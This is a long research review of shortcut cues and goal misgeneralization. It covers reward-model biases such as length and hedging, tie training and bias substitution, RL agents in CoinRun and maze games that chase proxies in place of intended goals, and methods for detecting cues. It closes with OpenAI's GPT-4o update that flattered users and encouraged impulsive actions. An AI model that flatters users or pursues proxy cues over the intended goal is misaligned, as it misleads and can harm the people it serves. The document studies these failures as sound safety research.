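To test ties on a language model, the researchers had a small Llama model choose between two hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which was better. Irrelevant features, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in training.

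| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Ties with small differences in irrelevant features added | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Ties with large differences in irrelevant features added | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two sets of ties were the same size, so the amount of extra data can't explain why one worked better. The irrelevant features also reversed together, so a model that had switched from relying on the building's age to relying on the size of the lobby would still have failed.

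A reader of the researchers' summary, *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, objected that weakening the correlation in the data seemed like cheating. The researchers replied that ties are an especially easy way to change the data. To build pairs in which the better answer has less of a cue, a developer must know the cue and be able to measure it. Ties work even against cues that nobody has identified, as long as some of the tied answers differ in them.

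But someone has to judge whether the two answers are equally good. If judges mistake a persuasive answer for a good one, they will make the same mistake when they label ties. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say that ties address ambiguous feedback, not wrong feedback. More careful judgments can still help, because the ties they produce can reduce the reward model's reliance on cues that fool hasty judges.

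A tie is useful for training only if the model scores the two answers differently, so in *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) chose the ties with the largest differences in score. With 500 ties in a similar hotel task, accuracy under a reversed correlation was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random. In a task where safer answers usually contained more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The researchers had constructed these ties themselves. In ordinary preference data, a large difference in score may mean that the answers aren't really tied, so this method could select pairs that someone mislabeled as ties. Building reliable ties for such data is still an open problem.

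### Does removing one bias strengthen another?

In Scimeca and colleagues' image tests, networks that could no longer use color followed scale instead. Lamparth and colleagues argue that something similar happens when developers correct a reward for one bias at a time, and they call it *reward bias substitution*. They define it by comparing a chatbot trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. Substitution has occurred if the second chatbot's answers have a different average level of some other irrelevant feature and their true quality is no higher. If quality falls without such a change, they call it overcorrection.

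They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a Skywork reward model minus a penalty for length. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, and repeated each run four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
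| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and the chatbot's tendency to give in to the user didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty hadn't affected confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes in both. This is probably because expressing doubt takes words. Reward models already score hedged answers lower, and the penalty further discouraged hedging.

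This is good evidence that a correction for length can have harmful side effects, but weaker evidence that the pressure "moved" to confidence. Shorter answers may be less accurate because they leave less room to work out a fact, in which case the loss of accuracy is mainly due to overcorrection. The definition of substitution doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it includes any change in another irrelevant feature without a gain in quality. Shortening the answers while holding stated confidence fixed would help to distinguish them.

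Standard benchmarks can miss such side effects because they score a fixed set of answers, while training changes which answers the chatbot gives. Lamparth and colleagues prove that more measurements of the same answers can't fix this. They construct four cases in which every such measurement, even of true quality, is identical, yet the correction succeeds in one case and causes substitution or overcorrection in others. The cases differ only in the chatbot that training starts from. To tell them apart, developers must train the chatbot or select its answers with both the original and corrected rewards, then compare the quality and other features of the results.

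A reward model's bias can reverse without changing its overall accuracy. When Shinoda and colleagues applied an existing length correction to FsfairX, its overall accuracy on RM-Bench stayed at 71.3%, but the correction replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. Accuracy fell from 88% to 60% when the better answer was more elaborate, and rose from 50% to 80% when it was plainer.

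Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove such biases and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. In twelve others, researchers measured an improvement in the trained chatbot but did not check enough other features. In the remaining thirteen, they did not measure the trained chatbot's true quality. Substitution could therefore be common, but the review does not show that it is. The standard is also hard to meet, because developers can only check the features they have listed.

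Some methods for making reward models ignore irrelevant cues have had convincing results in their own tests. Yang and colleagues trained a reward model to separate features that matter for preferences from those that don't, without telling it which cues to ignore. To test it, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When they added the phrase to answers in the test data regardless of quality, a standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while theirs lost only 1.7 points.

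A chatbot trained with their reward model also solved 74.0% of the math problems, compared with 67.8% for the standard model. A correct solution is the intended goal, so substitution can't have canceled the benefit. The evidence is weaker for open conversation, because another language model judged the answers and may have its own biases.

Shinoda and colleagues report that adjusting a small share of the units inside a reward model reduced bias without the usual trade-offs. It may have avoided them partly because it changed little. With FsfairX, the adjustment raised accuracy on pairs whose better answer was shorter only from 77.9% to 78.0%. A plain length penalty raised it to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs whose better answer was longer. Still, chatbots trained on the adjusted scores won more comparisons in most cases, while training with the penalty usually lowered the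 win rate.

Fein and colleagues had more success with length by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal representation. To test the correction, they generated 64 answers to each math problem and kept the one with the highest score. The correction nearly eliminated the link between score and length, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same method reduced the bias against hedging, but it could not make reward models agree less with users who were wrong without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

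## What have controlled experiments shown about the goals agents learn?

In a simulated world, researchers can choose which features go together in training, separate them afterward, and repeat the test hundreds of times. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reported the first experiments of this kind on goal misgeneralization. They used modified versions of Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen.

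### CoinRun, the cheese maze, and keys and chests

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still crossed the levels skillfully, but it usually ignored the coin and went to the end.

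An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would have missed an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often, so it did attract them slightly.

The researchers then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels was enough to make the agents miss the coin far less often, and larger shares helped more.

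In a second game, a mouse searched mazes for cheese that always lay in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at varying spots in a region around the corner. These agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though the corner often had no cheese.

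Another maze experiment ruled out location as a cue by placing the goal at random. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Going to the gem is an error only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, and the training reward did not distinguish that goal from seeking yellow objects.

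In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. The keys were the cue in this game, and collecting them was a means to the intended goal of opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn as a goal because the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards.

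### The actor and the critic learned different cues

Either "go right" or "go to the wall at the end" could describe what the CoinRun agent learned. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right.

The training method used two networks that shared most of their layers. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The actor learns to do whatever the critic's estimates favor. In CoinRun, those estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. They peaked when the agent was touching the wall and fell after it passed through.

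So the critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor it trained had learned to go right. Anyone who used the critic's estimates to predict the agent's behavior would have expected it to stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues warn that an actor could go wrong in this way even if its critic had learned to value the coin.

### Defining a goal by comparing two models

To define goal misgeneralization formally, one needs a way to tell whether an agent is pursuing any goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path the agent takes. One is a mixture of goal-directed agents, each trying to maximize some reward function R. The other is a mixture of "devices," which are policies that nobody has optimized for anything. Each mixture gives the path a probability:

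p_agent(path) = sum over R of P(R) × P(path given R)

p_device(path) = sum over devices d of P(d) × P(path given d)

A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new conditions and p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

Suppose an agent takes ten steps straight to one square of a 400-square grid. If the agent has a goal, which is equally likely to be any square, and takes the right step 90% of the time, the probability of this path is at least 0.9^10 / 400, or about 0.0009. If it instead moves in one of four directions at random, the probability is 0.25^10, which is about 900 times smaller. The path is therefore good evidence that the agent has a goal, even if it leads to the wrong square.

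To check the definition, the researchers generated paths on a 20-by-20 grid. Some went to where the goal had been in training, as the cheese-seeking mouse did, and the comparison gave these a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. It gave a 7% probability to paths that imitated a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random whenever it was off that route.

The definition thus separates misgeneralization from capability failure in a simple case. But the researchers used rules to build those paths, and they did not apply the calculation to the CoinRun agent. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that it is hard to say beforehand how probable each possible goal is.

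### Why did the agents choose the yellow gem?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to study the goals they learn. They first noticed a flaw in the original maze. The software shrank each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent received it, which made the line invisible about half the time and the gem invisible about a fifth of the time. Agents in that maze may have gone to the gem because they could see it more often than the line.

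They redrew both objects to keep them visible, and used small mazes without dead ends. Most of the 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line in these mazes still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so poor visibility did not fully explain the preference.

The rest of the explanation is largely how computers store color. A picture is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and zero in blue, so an agent can find a yellow line with the red grid, the green grid, or both. When the researchers offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents preferred it to the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and their training levels.

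If this explanation is right, agents that rely on the green grid should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this on 100 new agents trained against black backgrounds. One preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other, which is a substantial link, but other factors may also matter. One agent preferred a green line to a red line but a red line to a yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

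Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Developers usually train an expensive model only once, so they cannot tell from that run whether the model's behavior is typical.

### A partner that leads the wrong way

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that followed a partner through colored spheres in the wrong order. This agent had more information than the CoinRun agent because it received its latest reward or penalty as an input. It could in principle have stopped following and tried other orders.

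Training had given the agent no reason to stop following its partner, which had always been right when it was present. The agent's only difficulty was remembering the order after the partner disappeared. The developers had also given the agent an extra training task of predicting where the partner was, which probably made the partner more salient. This case is unusual because nobody set out to produce the error. Shah and colleagues found it in an agent that other researchers had built, and those researchers suggested training with a wider range of partners.

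An agent can also create the new conditions itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent earned a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught it. It could pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. Agents trained in 25-step games nearly always had monsters around them. When the researchers let these agents play for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step games had encountered levels without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step games.

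A language model can pick up an unintended goal from a prompt alone. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked arithmetic problems. Each problem had exactly two unknown quantities, and the model in the examples asked the user for each one. When Gopher was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples provide little evidence of how often agents learn the wrong goal.

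### Predicting an agent's choices from its training

A useful theory of goal misgeneralization should predict which features an agent will pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find colored shapes in small mazes and tried to predict the agents' later choices from their training alone.

Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross. Many then trained on a second object, such as a black ring. Some of the mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. For the tests, Brown and Young combined four colors and six shapes into 24 objects, including a color and two shapes that had never been training goals. Every agent faced each of the 276 possible pairs 100 times. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

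Training had never rewarded one unfamiliar object over another, so the agents' choices between them could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. As in the Bradley-Terry formula for reward models, the difference between two scores determines how often the agent should choose one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

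That figure shows that each agent's choices were fairly consistent with each other. The scores came from the same agent's other choices, so the figure isn't a prediction from training. The scores do make patterns in the agents' preferences easier to see.

Shapes generally influenced the agents' choices more than colors did, and the cross had the most influence. An agent trained on a red cross pursued crosses more than red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond pursued red objects more than diamonds. Black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had the least influence of the training features.

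Agents also kept preferences they had learned from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the new feature, much as in gradient starvation. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross.

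### Deriving the similarity formula

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model that leaves out the network. In its simplest form, each feature i has a fixed salience sᵢ and a learned weight wᵢ that starts at zero. Each object has one color and one shape, and its value V is the sum of sᵢ × wᵢ over those two features. The agent reaches its training goal with probability 1/(1 + e^(−V)), so training raises V.

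Each training step changes a weight in proportion to how much V depends on it. For the goal's own features, that rate is sᵢ. For all other features it is zero. After training, each of the goal's features therefore has a weight of k × sᵢ, with the same k for both. A feature contributes sᵢ × wᵢ = k × sᵢ² to an object's value, and a different object gets value only from the features it shares with the goal. Dividing its value by the goal's value cancels k:

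value of object / value of goal = (sum of s² over shared features) / (sum of s² over the goal's features)

Suppose shape has a salience of 2 and color a salience of 1, and the agent trains on a red cross. Salience is squared for the same reason as in the earlier calculation with two features, so the denominator is 2² + 1² = 5. A black cross shares the shape and gets four fifths of the red cross's value. A red ring shares the color and gets one fifth. A blue ring shares neither and gets nothing.

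Turning these fractions into choices requires the goal's final value. The model includes a bonus of strength τ for keeping choices uncertain, so the benefit of raising the goal's value V is proportional to 1 − τV, and V stops rising at 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, which gives the red cross a value of 1.43, the black cross 1.15 and the red ring 0.29. Reaching neither object has a value of zero. In a maze with a black cross and a red ring, the probability of each outcome is proportional to e raised to its value, so the agent should reach the black cross first 57% of the time and the red ring first 24%.

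The same model accounts for what happens in a second stage of training. Suppose the agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring. Because the ring is red, it starts the second stage with 0.2 of the value it needs. Training adds the other 0.8, divided between color and shape in the ratio 1 to 4.

| Feature | Value after red cross | Value after red cross, then red ring | Value after red ring only |
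|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Red | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Each value is a fraction of the trained goal's value. The cross keeps all its value because nothing in the second stage changes its weight. Red becomes stronger, and the ring ends up weaker than it would have without the first stage. Given a black cross and a black ring, this agent should prefer the cross, even though it trained on a ring last. Reversing the stages would reverse that preference. The order wouldn't matter if the goals had no feature in common, and Brown and Young saw strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

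In the full model, training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another. For example, training on rings lowers the value of crosses. If we ignore a small negative starting value, the fitted model gives a black cross 69% of the value of a red cross, and a red ring 25%.

The full model, fitted to all 298 agents with 57 parameters in total, correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of pairs. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young left out runs in which the agent reached neither object. Leaving out those runs can't change which object was ahead, so the drop must come from pairs that had previously counted as near-ties, probably because the agent seldom reached either object. The 79.0% is likely the fairer figure to compare with the 89.7% from individual scores, which also concerned only the choice between two objects.

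The full model scored 87.7%. A version that included only the last stage of training scored 77.3% on the same measure, and one that included both goals but not their order scored 87.1%. Earlier training therefore mattered a good deal, though the order of the stages usually made little difference.

These accuracy figures come from agents used to fit the model, but its average error was barely higher on held-out agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than chance. One weakness is that they trained each agent with a single random seed. Their many similar training sequences partly make up for this in the averages. But the seed mattered so much in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes that retraining individual agents could change the accounts of what they learned.

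### Why did shape win here and color win in the earlier maze?

Brown and Young attribute the strength of shape as a cue to convolutional networks, which other researchers have found to classify images by shape more than by color. This can't be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues also used convolutional networks, and their agents followed color.

The differences between the pictures probably matter more. The earlier maze often shrank the line until it vanished, which made its shape a poor guide. Brown and Young drew each object on a square of 16 by 16 pixels and did not shrink the picture afterward, so a cross stayed recognizable. The earlier maze's yellow line and yellow gem both stand out in the red and green grids, so an agent using either grid could find both objects. Brown and Young's red, green and blue each used a single grid, and their black objects were the same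 color as the walls.

How salient a feature is depends on the network and on how the feature appears in the pictures, so neither set of experiments shows that agents in general prefer shape or color. Training one kind of network on both sets of pictures, with several random seeds, would show how much of the difference comes from the pictures.

### A language model and a useless key

The agents described so far learned their goals from rewards in one game, but a language model can also act as an agent, with its goal stated in the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move through mazes drawn with text symbols and reach a goal square in as few steps as possible.

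In some mazes, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked the way, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model picked it up in 17 of 100 runs. Overall, 97.2% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the suboptimal moves headed toward the key.

In a third kind of maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in the same mazes without a key. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

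Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which described keys and doors in detail and, even when the maze had no door, stressed that the model must pick up the key before opening one. The researchers had also set the model to reason only briefly. Running the same mazes without the instructions about keys and doors, or with a useless object that has no role in games, would help distinguish the two explanations.

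The 75% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Some wrong moves would bring the model closer to a key even if the key had no effect, and the researchers don't report how many. Still, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs with a useless key and no door, so the key seems to have diverted it from its goal without replacing that goal.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

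Adding a few levels that separate the cue from the goal worked in CoinRun, but the developer has to know which levels to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a training method that searches for such levels automatically using *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score.

Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of levels. In *minimax-regret* training, an adversary picks the mix on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on that mix. In the earlier example, where one level in a thousand has the coin somewhere else, ordinary training barely corrects an agent that always moves to the right. But the agent may lose a full point on that one level, so the adversary would choose it repeatedly until the agent learned to collect the coin. The adversary needs no information about the cue because it selects levels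 by regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this works if the adversary always finds the highest regret. Because the agent can see the whole level, some policy does as well as possible on every level and so has zero regret. If training comes within a small amount ε of that ideal, the agent's regret is at most ε on the worst mix of levels, and therefore on any other mix, including the one it meets after training. The theorem requires that the adversary can choose from all the levels the agent will later meet, and that the reward is correct on all of them.

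One study used three small grid worlds. In the first, the goal was a piece of cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the game keys and chests. The share of training levels that separated the cue from the goal ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

With ordinary training, agents followed the cue until that share reached about 10% in the corner maze and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

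The adversaries helped in most cases. One stored levels on which the agent seemed to have high regret and trained the agent on them again. A more flexible one also made small edits to the stored levels. In the corner maze, every version succeeded when only 1% of levels separated the cue from the goal. The best version combined editing with a program that solved each level to calculate the exact regret. It worked in all three worlds at every share of such levels above zero.

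Real tasks seldom come with a program that can calculate the best possible score. To do without one, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated the best score on a level as the highest any agent had achieved there during training. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent spends so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one chest. The estimated best score is then 1, which the agent already gets, so its estimated regret is zero even though its true regret is about 2. The adversary would therefore pass over a level the agent needs to train on. In the keys and chests environment, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training when it used estimated regret.

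An adversary also can't replay a kind of level that never appears. When no training level separated the cue from the goal, the method worked only if the edits could create levels that did. For the corner maze, the editor had to be able to move the cheese out of the corner. Such an editor is easy to build for a grid world, but for a robot or a chatbot, developers would need a way to generate realistic situations that vary a cue they haven't identified.

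### Is "goal" the right word?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal. In their view, attempts to do so measure only how well a chosen mathematical model fits the system.

Some of their examples are extreme. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering at random fits that goal as well as any other behavior. This example has little bearing on CoinRun, where the agent crossed difficult levels in one direction and could have collected the coin on the way.

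Their point about granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger, and its behavior in one maze fits all three. The same problem arose in the experiments on agents. The test with the permeable wall showed that the CoinRun agent was going right, not to the wall. "Prefers yellow" seemed to describe the maze agents well until Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered them a green line. "Relies on the green grid" then described many of them better.

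Both examples suggest that two descriptions of a goal can be told apart by testing the agent in a situation where they predict different behavior. No series of tests will rule out every alternative, so a stated goal remains a hypothesis about what the agent will do next, though it can be a well-supported one. That is enough for Shah and colleagues' definition, which is based on behavior alone.

Arghal and colleagues raise a different problem. An agent's behavior can be misleading about its goal when the agent has the wrong picture of its surroundings. A model whose map of a maze places the exit two squares to the left of its true position may take a wrong turn while pursuing the right goal. The researchers therefore want to compare an agent's actions with its map of the maze, as inferred from its internal states.

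Brown and Young's agents had graded preferences for several colors and shapes at once, some left over from earlier training, so the word "goal" overstates what they learned in one respect, by suggesting a single aim. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross doesn't have one wrong goal that a developer could find and replace. According to their model, further training on red crosses would leave its preference for blue largely in place, because a red cross gives the agent no reason to value blue less.

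## Can tests of behavior expose the cue before deployment?

A developer who suspects a particular cue can usually test for it with a few hundred well-chosen cases. The procedure is much the same as Pfungst's with Clever Hans:

1. List the features that could have served as a cue in training.
2. For each one, build cases in which the cue and the goal call for different behavior.
3. Compare the system's behavior in these cases with its behavior in similar cases without the conflict.
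4. Estimate how often the cue wins.

The first step is usually the hardest.

### How many conflict cases does a test need?

Suppose a model has to pick the better of two answers, and the suspected cue is length. In 980 of 1,000 test pairs, the better answer is also the longer one. A model that always picks the longer answer scores 98%, and a model that judges quality but errs at random on 2% of pairs scores about the same. On the 20 pairs where the better answer is shorter, the model that follows length gets all of them wrong and the model that judges quality gets nearly all of them right, so a developer who scores those pairs separately will see the difference.

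Occasional cue-following is much harder to detect. If a model follows the cue in a share p of conflict cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that follows length in 10% of conflicts has a 12% chance of getting all 20 pairs right, and one that follows it in 1% has an 82% chance. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs 299 conflict cases without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05.

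| Conflict cases, all passed | Highest plausible rate of following the cue (95% confidence) | Ordinary test cases needed if 2% are conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 2,950 |
| 299 | 1% | 14,950 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 149,750 |

If the model fails one case, the developer needs 473 cases to reach the same 1% limit. Building conflict cases on purpose is therefore far more efficient than waiting for them to turn up in ordinary test data.

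The calculation is valid only if the cases are independent and resemble the conflicts that arise in use. Three hundred copies of one question with the names changed may provide little more evidence than one case. The calculation also doesn't measure how common conflicts are. If 2% of real cases are conflicts and the system follows the cue in half of them, this error will occur in 1% of real cases.

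A classifier may also get a conflict case wrong because the case is harder. Ravuru and Srivastava check for this in UNMASK, their tool for finding cues in text data. They take examples that contain the cue but not the label it usually accompanies, measure how often the classifier gives that label anyway, and compare this rate with the rate when the cue is absent. If a classifier wrongly answers "contradiction" for 30% of sentence pairs with a negative word and 10% of pairs without one, poor overall accuracy can't easily explain the gap.

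### Ways to build the test

The most direct test is to change only the suspected cue in a case, so that any change in behavior must come from the edit. With text, it is difficult to do this without changing which answer is right. To build training data, for example, *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model add a suspected cue to the worse of two answers while preserving its meaning and quality. By contrast, a prompt reproduced in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) asks for a rewrite that improves an answer on one named attribute and also makes it the better answer overall. If the score then rises, the reward model may be responding to the attribute or to the overall improvement.

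Changing one feature at a time can also miss a cue that has a substitute. Suppose a classifier needs one of two cues to reach its answer, and either is enough. Removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so both look harmless. Removing both would expose the problem but wouldn't show how much each contributes.

Developers can avoid editing by dividing existing test data into groups and reporting the model's accuracy on the worst one. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not. They grouped the comments by label and by which of eight identities they mentioned, such as Muslim or black, which gave 16 groups. BERT was right 92.6% of the time on average but only 59.0% in its worst group. RoBERTa did even worse, at 55.7%, although it had resisted the word-overlap cue much better than BERT, so passing a test for one cue evidently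 gives little assurance that a model will resist another.

This method requires labeled groups, each large enough to measure. The lowest of many scores is also partly due to chance. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% in each of 16 groups, and each group has 100 test cases, its lowest group score will average about 85%.

Removing an essential input, as researchers did with medical images, takes less work because it needs no conflict cases. The test assumes that nobody could answer properly from what remains. A high score then shows that the remaining input contains a usable cue, which is a serious fault in the test questions. It doesn't show that the model would use the cue when given the full input.

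Testing at a new site exposes a system's reliance on a cue if the cue is peculiar to the old site. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that come from how people collected the data from correlations that exist in the world. If one photographer took all the pictures of waterbirds and signed them, the signature predicts the label only in that collection, and pictures from elsewhere will expose a classifier that relies on it. But waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do, so a classifier that relies on a water background will do fairly well almost anywhere. The correlation between chest tubes and collapsed lungs in X-rays also exists in the world.

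### Cues nobody has thought of

UNMASK automates the search for candidate cues. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, for example one that checks whether the second sentence contains a negative word. The tool then runs the code on every example and counts how often the pattern accompanies each label. It keeps a pattern only if the association is statistically significant in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking.

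For the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the language model proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, and the statistical tests and a final ranking reduced these to 10. To test whether a classifier used them, UNMASK had one language model rewrite examples to remove a pattern and a second check that the right answer had not changed. It then measured how far the classifier's probability for the pattern's usual label fell. Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered it by 15 percentage points on average, and removing negative words lowered it by about 8.

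These measurements depend on the quality of the edits. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the right answer. The other six could alone produce an average fall of up to 6 points in a classifier that responded to them correctly, and the weakest effects confirmed for BERT were just under 7. But bad edits are an unlikely explanation for those effects, because a real change in the right answer should have affected both classifiers, and RoBERTa barely responded when the tool removed the same patterns.

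The test did not confirm an effect on either classifier for the pattern most strongly associated with a label. That pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, which multiplied the odds of a contradiction by 10. Ravuru and Srivastava take the test result as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. But they report an average effect of 7.4 points for the pattern, close to that of negative words. The pattern appears in only about twenty of the 5,000 examples they sampled, so the test may have had too few cases to confirm a real effect.

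In a more convincing check on film reviews, UNMASK found words such as "terrible" and "superb" that correlated strongly with the verdict. Thirteen patterns across two datasets were common enough to test, and none had a significant effect on BERT when the edits preserved the review's meaning. The editing step can therefore reject candidates that pass the correlation test.

On CivilComments, UNMASK found patterns covering six of the eight identities without access to the identity labels, but it missed "male" and "female." Ranking single words by their association with toxicity found only insults. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's final layer on groups balanced with UNMASK's patterns, accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% using hand-labeled identities.

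Among the ten "spurious" patterns in that task, derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect. Insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier that responds to them is mostly working as intended. UNMASK can show that a classifier uses a feature, but a person still has to decide whether the feature is a cue or part of the goal.

UNMASK also can't propose a topic or a writing style as a pattern, because these are hard to express as a line of code that returns true or false. When several confirmed patterns occur in the same example, UNMASK normally removes them together. This guards against the model using one pattern as a substitute for another, but it attributes the combined effect to each pattern. In the toxicity task, removing only exclamations, such as interjections, had no significant effect on BERT, although removing them along with other patterns did.

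Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench 2, a set of answers for testing reward models. It picked out length, formatting, apologetic refusals and, in math, a teacherly opening line. They did not test whether any reward model relies on these features. In the category that tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidates survived. The data may contain no such cue, or they may contain one that the tool can't express.

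*RewardExplainer* starts from a reward model's scores instead of correlations in the data. For 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, it generated possible explanations for each difference in score and used edited answers to filter them, which left six potential biases. Fifty pairs are enough to reveal common biases but will often miss rare ones. A bias that affects 1% of pairs has a 61% chance of affecting none of the 50. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead tests seven attributes chosen in advance, including length, formatting, confidence and agreement. This allows a more thorough check of each attribute but can't reveal biases outside those seven.

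For models that process images, Ravuru and Srivastava cite a tool called SpurLens, which compares accuracy on images that happen to contain a cue with accuracy on images that don't. They object that this measures correlation, since the two sets of images may differ in other ways.

### What laboratories check before release

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It started withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI had run beforehand: standard test sets, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and a trial with a small number of users. Results on the test sets generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some staff thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the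 users' reactions.

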